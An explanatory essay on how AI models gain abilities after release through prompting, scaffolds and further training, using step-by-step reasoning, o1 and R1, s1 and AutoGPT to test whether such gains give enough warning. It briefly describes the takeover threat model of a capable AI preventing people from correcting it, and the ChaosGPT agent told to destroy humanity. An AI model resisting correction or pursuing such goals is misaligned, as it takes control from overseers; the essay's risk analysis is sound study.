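# Capability gains found after an AI model's release, and whether they give enough warning

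## The argument and what it assumes

A year after its release, an AI model can often do things that nobody saw it do at launch, even if the model itself hasn't changed, because its users keep finding better instructions, tools and programs to run it with. This worries people who study the risks of AI, because a developer can test a model, find nothing dangerous and turn out months later to have been wrong. Optimists reply that these gains come in small steps and in public, so people can see each one and deal with it before the next. The strength of that reply depends on how models gain abilities, which differs from case to case.

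A recent, harmless example involves robots. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a new model for professional work, with sections on computer use, coding and cybersecurity but none on robots. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reported the release on 17 November. Eight days later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It had GPT-6.2 Astra and other language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from household and light industrial work, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor.

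Each model got five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it had written during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's everyday model GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at the piano, the abacus or the conveyor. All the models did badly at the chores. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

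### From training to elicitation

Developers train a language model in stages. The main training run adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. This run takes so much computation that few organisations can afford one. Shorter rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Many developers release the model by selling access while keeping the parameters on their own machines, so they can see how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. Others release an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so no provider sees how people use it.

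*Elicitation* means getting a trained model to show what it can do. A better-worded prompt, or request, may be enough. Other methods give the model tools such as a web browser, let it use more computation on each answer, or add a little further training. Much elicitation now happens through the *scaffold* (sometimes called a harness), the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A scaffold sends it a description of the situation, carries out the action the model writes in reply, feeds back the result, and repeats until the task is finished. Artificial Analysis used scaffolds built for coding, and the practice notes served as memory between runs.

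A test score therefore depends on both the model and the setup in which it is tested. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026), of the data company Toloka, tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of trials on a harder object-selection test when it steered the arms from camera images, but in only 25% on a simpler test when it could only choose ready-made movements from text descriptions. Anthropic found that results with other robots also depended on the setup. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

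Measurements taken during training miss capabilities that people unlock later. Developers track how well a model predicts text and run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But they can only run the benchmarks with the prompts and scaffolds available at the time, so the results don't reflect techniques invented months later. Prediction error is even less of a guide. A developer can infer from a falling error that the model is improving in general, but not which jobs it will manage once someone connects it to a browser, a chemistry laboratory or a robot.

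The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what people have seen a model do and what it could do with the best known techniques. An *overhang* is a large gap that a little effort would close quickly. Who closes the gap also matters. *Private elicitation* is finding and using these untapped capabilities where outsiders cannot see them, whether in a laboratory, a state agency or a criminal group.

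### How large the gains are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these gains. It covers *post-training enhancements*, meaning any techniques that improve a model after its main training run at a small fraction of that run's cost. The term overlaps heavily with elicitation, since a prompt that reveals an ability also counts as an enhancement. The paper sorts the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for further training.

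Comparing the kinds is awkward, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a quiz are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues converted everything into training computation, the input that most reliably makes models better across the board. The *compute-equivalent gain* of an enhancement is the number of times more training computation that would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

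1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with computation *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The models with and without the enhancement should both be trained as efficiently as possible. Otherwise, the measured gain could include compensation for poor training. Published results rarely allow an exact estimate, so many of the figures are lower bounds. For example, if a small model with the enhancement outperforms a large model without it, the gain must be greater than the ratio of the large model's training computation to the small model's.

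Chain-of-thought prompting is one example. The user puts a few samples of written-out reasoning into the prompt, and the model then reasons step by step before it answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger version took about 9 times as much training computation (540 divided by 62). The prompting therefore produced a gain above 9 without any extra training, though the longer answers take up to ten times as much computation to produce.

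To train the verifier, researchers had a model attempt 7,500 mathematics word problems, 100 times each, and then trained a copy of it to predict which solutions were correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the copy rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. With this addition, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion that had only had ordinary further training on the same problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain is equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the computation used in the original training run.

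| Kind of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of main training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and calendar (Toolformer) | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Above 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
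| Solution choice | Verifier | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training on the model's own checked puzzles | Above 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most one-time costs were below 1% of the cost of the main training run. The exceptions included a carefully cleaned set of scientific papers, at about 10%. Epoch AI's web summary with the same title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives the typical gain as 5 to 30 times.

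These estimates deserve less trust than their precision suggests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which were often meant to promote the technique. Google had undertrained the largest PaLM model for its size, which makes chain of thought look more effective than it is, and newer models gave smaller gains. Some estimates are absurdly high. Fitting a simple curve to results on one mathematics benchmark gives 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with a majority vote over many answers, and Davidson and colleagues themselves doubt that estimates of this kind are plausible. Separate gains also don't simply multiply. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques on the same task but had too little data to check.

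The measure works worst for enhancements that add entirely new kinds of task, as some scaffolds do. If a model cannot do a task at all without a scaffold, no amount of extra training computation matches the scaffolded version, and the ratio has no meaning. The humanoid is an example, since a language model with no connection to the robot scores zero however long its developer trains it. The range of examples still seems to give good support to the rough claim that cheap techniques often improve performance on particular tasks as much as five or more times the training computation would, even if any one of them is inaccurate.

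The low cost of these gains matters for policy as much as their size. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Some enhancements cost less than 0.01% of the main training run, which would be under $5,000 for GPT-4. Many people can afford that, and a regulator who watches only for very large training runs will miss it. The paper recommends testing models with the best enhancements available, treating the results as a lower bound, and leaving a safety buffer for later gains. It adds that developers might need a smaller buffer if they monitored how people used the model after release and stepped in when its abilities became risky.

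### The optimist reply

That last remark contains the optimistic argument in miniature. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Gains are small. Each new technique adds little compared with the distance between the first worrying ability and a dangerous one.
2. Gains appear in public. The people who find them publish or sell them, and no private group gets far ahead.
3. Someone notices. Somebody is measuring the relevant ability and recognises what a rise in it means.
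4. Someone can act in time. Developers, defenders or governments finish their response before anyone can do serious harm.

If all four premises hold, people will notice a dangerous ability early enough to act. The argument is consistent with models becoming dangerous after release, but it depends on every premise. For example, even a perfectly visible gain is no help if the only remedy takes longer than the danger does to arrive.

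OpenAI has for years defended the wider policy behind this argument, which it calls iterative deployment. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of this defense, contrasting two pictures of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in one sudden leap, so people can only rehearse for it, and it makes sense to treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather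 than opposes safety."

OpenAI's own statements make the argument less reassuring. The company concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that it may have to restrict some future systems to trusted users. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) argues that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, which takes time. He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and expects periods in which developers must solve serious problems with governments before going further. OpenAI is also mostly discussing a sequence of models, each a little better than the last, whereas the concern here is a single model that improves after its release. The premises still apply, but although a developer can delay its next model, it cannot take back what the public has already learned to do with the current one.

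OpenAI also sells the models it releases, so a defence from someone outside the company carries more weight. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, offered one in Fortune (2025) while criticising the company's account of its own history. In 2019, OpenAI at first held back the parameters of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and it later described its treatment of the model as a product of the discontinuous picture. Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, which made it an early case of iterative deployment. A year later Altman also traced the strategy back to GPT-2, though he called the original concern "a misplaced worry." Brundage and OpenAI disagree about how much caution gradual release allows. Brundage considers holding a model back for a while part of the method, which makes sense because people learn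 from one release during the pause before the next. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has made a related case for developing AI agents in public.

The opposing view, long associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a sufficiently capable AI system could prevent people from correcting it, so the first attempt to make such a system safe must succeed. People may learn a lot from practice on weaker systems, but that practice cannot show that their methods will work on the first system whose failure they could not undo.

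### When there is enough warning

Two lengths of time decide whether the optimists are right in a given case. *Warning time* runs from the first public sign of a dangerous ability to the moment someone can use that ability to do serious harm. *Response time* is how long developers, defenders or governments need to act once they have noticed a sign. A simple inequality connects them to the four premises. It is only an illustration, drawn from no published model, and the numbers below are invented. The reply holds if

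(*D* − *W* − *J*) / *g* − *L* − *d* ≥ *R*

where

- *D* is the level of ability at which someone could do serious harm,
- *W* is the lower level that raises the alarm,
- *J* is the largest single jump that might occur,
- *g* is how much the publicly known level grows each month,
- *L* is the lead of the best private group, in months,
- *d* is the delay in noticing, in months, and
- *R* is the response time, in months.

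The distance from the alarm level to the danger level is *D* − *W*. A jump of size *J* covers part of that distance instantly. In the worst case the jump comes last, so steady growth only has to raise the public level from *W* to *D* − *J*, which takes (*D* − *J* − *W*)/*g* months. A private group reaches the danger level *L* months before the public does, so subtracting *L* gives the warning time. People take *d* months of that time to notice, and the remaining time must be at least as long as the response takes.

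Suppose the distance *D* − *W* is 12 points on some agreed scale, ability grows by 2 points a month, noticing takes one month and a response takes four. With no jump and no private lead, this leaves five usable months of warning, one more than the response needs. Changing any one of three quantities is enough to make the warning too short.

| Case | Months of warning left | Months needed | Does the reply hold? |
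|---|---|---|---|
| Steady public growth | 12/2 − 0 − 1 = 5 | 4 | Yes |
| A jump of 4 points | (12 − 4)/2 − 0 − 1 = 3 | 4 | No |
| A private lead of 2 months | 12/2 − 2 − 1 = 3 | 4 | No |
| A response that takes 6 months | 12/2 − 0 − 1 = 5 | 6 | No |

A jump can happen without a new technique. Davidson and colleagues observed that many enhancements only work once a model is large enough, so a method that has been public for a year can suddenly start working when a better model appears. Robot control again gives an idea of how large a jump can be. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a start-up that ranks robot-control systems, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on those tasks, relative to a fixed older system, rose 21-fold. Nine of the ten top-ranked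 systems were released in those months, so the gain came mostly from new models rather than better use of old ones. An estimate of *g* based on the previous year would still have been badly wrong.

The private lead is harder to estimate because outsiders do not see it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledged in September that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories. On the same day, the company's chief scientist called for the whole industry to slow down, as Constantin reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Publishing internal progress does not shorten a developer's lead, but it lets outsiders estimate *L*.

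Response time, *R*, varies most. A company that sells access to a model can block an account within hours, while a new law may take years. Repairing vulnerable software across thousands of organisations falls in between. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so *R* depends on how the developer released the model as well as on the danger.

The three failures can also defeat the argument in combination when none of them would alone. In the invented example, a 2-point jump leaves exactly four months, which is just enough, and so does a one-month private lead. If both happen, only three months are left, which is too few.

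## Step-by-step reasoning: found by users in 2020, trained in private by 2024

Step-by-step reasoning is harmless and its history is well documented, so we can use it to get real values for some of these quantities. A language model does far better on problems with several steps if it writes out its working before it answers. In 2020, users of OpenAI's GPT-3 found prompts that made the model do this and discussed them openly. By 2024, OpenAI had privately trained a model to reason at much greater length.

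Models can now solve problems harder than the school exams of that period. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Astra can do part of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

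### Users find it first

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon gave selected users access. The model got most multiplication problems wrong when people just asked for the answer. In July, early users found that it often got them right if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen. Some of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

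*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes how one player got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two copies of the model. One copy took the first number off the list, and the other kept the running total. It took patience, and a reader who tried a similar question got a useless reply. Another user that year, whose post appears in Branwen's *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory*, had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

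Paul Christiano later wrote that people had come up with step-by-step reasoning independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. Branwen calls it a discovery that nobody predicted. Both could be right, since OpenAI's staff could have discussed the idea without knowing how well it would work.

Branwen's explanation is that GPT-3 produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its only working memory is the text already in front of it. If it has to answer at once, it has to guess. Errors also compound, because a model that gets each step right with probability *P* gets all *n* steps right with probability *P*ⁿ. For a five-step problem, that is 59% when *P* is 90% and 95% when *P* is 99%. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and even a small rise in *P* makes the final answer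 much more likely to be right.

### What the prompt was worth

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named chain-of-thought prompting and published the first widely known measurements of it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples in the prompt and compared the results with those from the same examples showing only the answers. In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer.

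The main results come from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, and MultiArith, an easier set that also needs several steps.

| Addition to the prompt | Model | Benchmark | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples | GPT-3, later version | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Eight worked examples | Codex, OpenAI's programming model | GSM8K | 19.7% | 63.1% |
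| Eight worked examples | Google's PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| One sentence | GPT-3, later version | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| One sentence | GPT-3, later version | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps caused the improvement. When they had a model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did no better than with an ordinary prompt. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. They concluded that ordinary prompting gives "only a lower bound" on what a model can do.

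Kojima and colleagues found no gain from the method on common-sense questions. The score on one such benchmark rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but nearly all of the rise came from rewording the request for the final answer, which brought the model to 54.3% without any reasoning. Later searches for a better phrase added little to the gain from the first one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that produced a longer version of the sentence, which raised the MultiArith score by another 3.3 points, to 82.0%, and the GSM8K score by 2.3 points, to 43.0%.

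### Why so few people noticed

About eighteen months passed between users' first posts and the paper by Wei and colleagues. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak treats this as a case study in AI risk. He suggests that because people learned long after release that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, it may be impossible to evaluate a model reliably before releasing it.

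The case is a little weaker than that, because the GPT-3 in the table is a later version of the model people used in 2020. OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, on data running up to June 2021. The early posts show that the original could reason in steps with a lot of help, but they don't show that it could have tripled its score on a benchmark. Christiano says the idea failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method did not yet work very well. If he is right, some of the eighteen months was spent waiting for better models.

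A careful tester with access only to small models would have concluded that the trick was useless. Wei and colleagues found that the prompt made small models perform worse because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K. In a comment on *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*, a user reported trying the one-sentence prompt on GPT-J, a much smaller open-weight model, which made up three numbers and added them together.

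Branwen lists several rediscoveries of step-by-step reasoning, first by the open research group EleutherAI and then by academic groups, under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought". A safety team that reads a forum post about a game has no benchmark score to react to, and different names make it harder to see that several groups have found the same thing.

Even people who know what ability they are looking for can miss it. Wei and colleagues tried to write a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best attempts, but a third wrote a prompt that got the model to do it perfectly. If the first two had been the only testers, they would have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

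This history supports the optimists' second premise, that gains appear in public, but is strong evidence against the third, that someone notices. The delay *d* in the earlier inequality was around a year and a half for most of the field, and it did no harm because the ability was school-level arithmetic.

### Training a model to reason at length

A prompt can only draw out the kind of reasoning that a model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning goes further: the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI did not publish its recipe, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the experimental model R1-Zero, it worked like this:

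1. Take a problem whose answer a simple program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Score each attempt on whether the answer is right and the layout is correct. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
4. Compare each score *r* with the others in the group: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
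5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and those in attempts with a negative *A* less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model.
6. Repeat with new problems.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets *A* = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing about reaching the answer. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

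R1-Zero learned to reason at length without being shown examples. It reached the right answer more often when it checked its work or tried another approach, so training made those habits more common, and its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more when it reviewed its work.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high school students. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the single-attempt score as 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first reported. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training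 to produce R1, which scored 79.8%.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI did this first. It announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On a single attempt at the AIME, o1 scored 74.4%, o1-preview 44.6% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o 9.3%.

OpenAI's private work on this is harder to date. The announcement did not include when the method first worked. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, members of the o1 team discussed the "ah-ha moments" in developing a model code-named Strawberry. The private lead, *L*, was probably at least some months, since OpenAI had trained, tested and prepared the model before announcing it, but outsiders cannot determine its exact length.

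The methods behind o1 were less secret than the model itself. Branwen notes that by 2023 developers routinely trained models on written-out reasoning. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter item on the launch, says that Anthropic's models had already been generating reasoning that users didn't see. On the day OpenAI's post came out, van Doorn (2024) started a thread about it on a forum for computer-checked mathematics. Seven minutes later, Jason Rute replied that the approach was "very reminiscent" of methods that already worked for proving theorems. People in neighbouring fields had reason to expect something like o1, but they had no obvious way to know when it would arrive or how good it would be.

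OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This did little to slow rivals down. Google and Qwen, a Chinese group that makes popular open-weight models, both had experimental reasoning models before the end of 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its parameters and a description of the method. R1 matched o1's September score on the AIME.

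### Catching up with 1,000 examples

The cheapest reproduction came from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Stanford and other institutions. They set out to find the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

Most of the effort went into choosing the training data. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics and science, and had Google's reasoning model write out a solution to each. They removed badly formatted items and any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve. From the 24,496 left, they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. They then trained their own model to imitate these solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours.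 At a rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $21, not counting the data or failed experiments.

They also controlled how long the model reasoned, a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they cut it off and made the model answer. To lengthen it, they replaced the model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the word and found three.

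| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

The AIME scores come from only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 56.7% is a rise from 8 problems solved to 17. The model beat o1-preview in mathematics but was well behind it in science, where longer reasoning may not make up for missing knowledge. Adding "Wait" stopped helping after about six times, and adding it too often could send the model into a loop.

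Qwen had released the base model before anyone used this method on it. A tester who measured its mathematics at release would have had no obvious warning that a few hours of processor time could double its score. But the method relied on Google's model to write the solutions, so a small team could close the gap cheaply only after a large company had built a reasoning model to copy from.

### Did training unlock the ability or create it?

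Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that the model already had the ability to reason, because it had seen so much reasoning in its original training data, and that training on their 1,000 examples "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, more firmly treats the result as showing that the ability is latent in the model.

The training data give this view some support. By the researchers' grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. A model that improves after training on solutions that are nearly half wrong has probably learned a way of working rather than new mathematics. Other results fit less well. If the model already had the ability and any reminder could bring it out, the choice of examples should hardly matter. But training on 1,000 random questions raised the AIME score to only 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen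 purely for variety left it at 26.7%, where it had started.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts and computation. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. Under these definitions, imitation and reinforcement learning can each elicit or create capabilities, so the type of training doesn't determine which has happened.

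They distinguish four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training makes it more consistent.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up if the model tries often enough, and training makes it common.
- Reaching the behaviour takes a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary attempts almost never complete, so the model needs search, tools or feedback along the way.
- The behaviour is out of reach until someone adds new information or changes the model.

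The first two count as elicitation. The third is where creation begins, and the fourth needs more than the usual further training.

Their mathematics also explains why elicitation can look abrupt. When training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the best new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / β)

where *p*(*y*) is its original probability, *R*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that finds the right approach once in 1,000 attempts, and give right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.2, the right approach rises to about 13% of attempts. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 96%. A modest change in the training settings turns a model that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds, although the right approach was within reach all along.

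Repeated sampling is the natural way to test whether the original model already had the ability. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will almost always fail a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the original model succeeds when given enough tries, training probably elicited the ability.

The s1 experiment isn't quite this test. Muennighoff and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 64 answers per question from the untrained Qwen model, and it still couldn't match the trained one. But a majority vote discards rare correct answers, which are the ones that matter here. A fairer test would check whether any of the answers was right.

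R1-Zero is harder to classify. The starting model could already solve some AIME problems, which suggests elicitation. But although DeepSeek penalised movement away from a reference model, it replaced that reference with the latest version every 400 steps, over 10,400 steps in all. Small changes could have added up to a large one, and problems the model had almost no chance of solving at the start may have become solvable partway through training. The published results seem to favour elicitation for s1 and leave the question open for R1-Zero. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no single agreed measure, so the boundary also depends on how many attempts one allows.

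The two answers call for different precautions. If training mostly elicits an ability the model already has, that ability is present in released models, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall, and a small budget may be enough to bring it out. That shortens the warning, but testers can sample a model thousands of times before release, check the answers automatically and treat rare successes as a forecast. If training creates the ability, sampling the old model won't reveal it. The first group to develop it may then need a large training effort, which leaves fewer groups to watch.

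The second answer is less reassuring once the first group has succeeded, because others may then be able to copy even an expensive ability cheaply. A model trained to imitate another can learn behaviours it would not have found by itself. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, this worked better than running the same reinforcement learning on the small models directly.

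### How sudden was it?

The size of o1's improvement over earlier models depends on the test, and the headline AIME figures make it look like a sudden jump. One rough way to compare tests is to convert scores into odds of success, so that a score of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 28 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 12 |
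| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 1.3 |

Measured from the ordinary Qwen model's 26.7% on the AIME, the odds rose 8-fold instead of 28-fold. Scores on easier benchmarks had also been rising for years. On GSM8K, the best published score was 55% in 2021. PaLM reached 74% in 2022 by voting over several chains of thought, and by September 2024 OpenAI reported that leading models did too well on GSM8K for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them. Someone who followed only GSM8K would have seen scores rise steadily and then level off near the maximum, with no sign of the jump on harder problems.

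Inside OpenAI the change was probably more gradual. The company's charts, which plot computation on a logarithmic scale, show o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly with more training and with more time spent on each answer. DeepSeek did see R1-Zero's accuracy jump once, after 8,200 training steps, when the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt. But most of what looked like a jump to the public was gradual improvement that it saw only once the model was released. *J* and *L* are separate quantities in the inequality, but here private work produced both, because OpenAI accumulated gains out of sight and then released them together.

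The optimists' argument fails most clearly when developers train a new ability in private. The first public sign of o1's level of ability was a model that already had it. If that ability had been dangerous, there would have been no earlier public model at, say, 30% on the AIME to serve as a warning. People would have had only what they could infer from ordinary models and older research.

A provider's controls would have helped for roughly four months at most. Until R1 was released, people who wanted a model as good as o1 had to get it from a company that could watch its customers and block them. Four months is long enough to close accounts or repair some software, but much too short to pass most legislation. R1 then made the ability available to anyone with enough hardware, and others trained models on its reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the next version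 of s1 replaced Google's worked solutions with R1's.

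## AutoGPT in 2023 and the case for improving agents in public

A game developer put AutoGPT, a scaffold for AI agents, online in spring 2023, long before it worked, whereas OpenAI released o1 only once it worked. AutoGPT's early release let people watch agents fail before agents could do much harm. Optimists hope that dangerous abilities will also fail in public before they can do much harm. In July 2023, Paul Christiano argued that researchers should publish what they learn about agents instead of keeping it quiet, and he used AutoGPT as one of his examples.

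### A loop around GPT-4

Toran Bruce Richards uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He did not train a model. His program sent requests to GPT-4 and acted on the replies:

1. The user names the agent, describes its role and gives it an objective, with up to five smaller goals.
2. GPT-4 breaks the objective into tasks and chooses an action, such as searching the web or writing a file.
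3. The program carries out the action and stores the result.
4. The result goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 chooses again.

With this loop, a user could make a single request instead of writing the series of prompts ChatGPT would have needed, as ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) explained.

The idea spread within days. AutoGPT went to the top of GitHub's list of trending projects, and by 15 April many developers had made their own versions (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). The best known was BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor who was new to GitHub and surprised that anyone ran his code. His original only wrote out what it would do, but other developers soon produced versions that acted on the internet.

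People also saw the dangers quickly. Kahn listed cyberattacks, fraud and automated misinformation, though the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told him that the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI. One user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets insulting people.

AutoGPT was bad at many of the tasks people gave it. It got stuck repeating the same task because it had no memory of what it had already done. It also relied on its own feedback, so later steps built on early mistakes. When a reporter asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

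Errors compound over an agent's steps as they do in step-by-step reasoning. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a 50-step task only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. A somewhat better model can therefore turn an impractical scaffold into a useful one.

The case still fits the optimists' argument well. The gain was small and public, and people noticed it within days, compared with about eighteen months for step-by-step reasoning.

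### Christiano's argument

At the time, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with an evaluation team that tested what agents could do. The team, now the separate organisation METR, had to decide how much to publish. Some people who worried about an AI takeover wanted it to publish little, because the results might attract investment or help others build better agents. Christiano thought the team would significantly reduce the risk of a takeover by publishing test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents did well and badly, and small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

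He defended sharing information about capabilities, but he was ambivalent about making agents improve faster. He tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents would do more good than harm, though he strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

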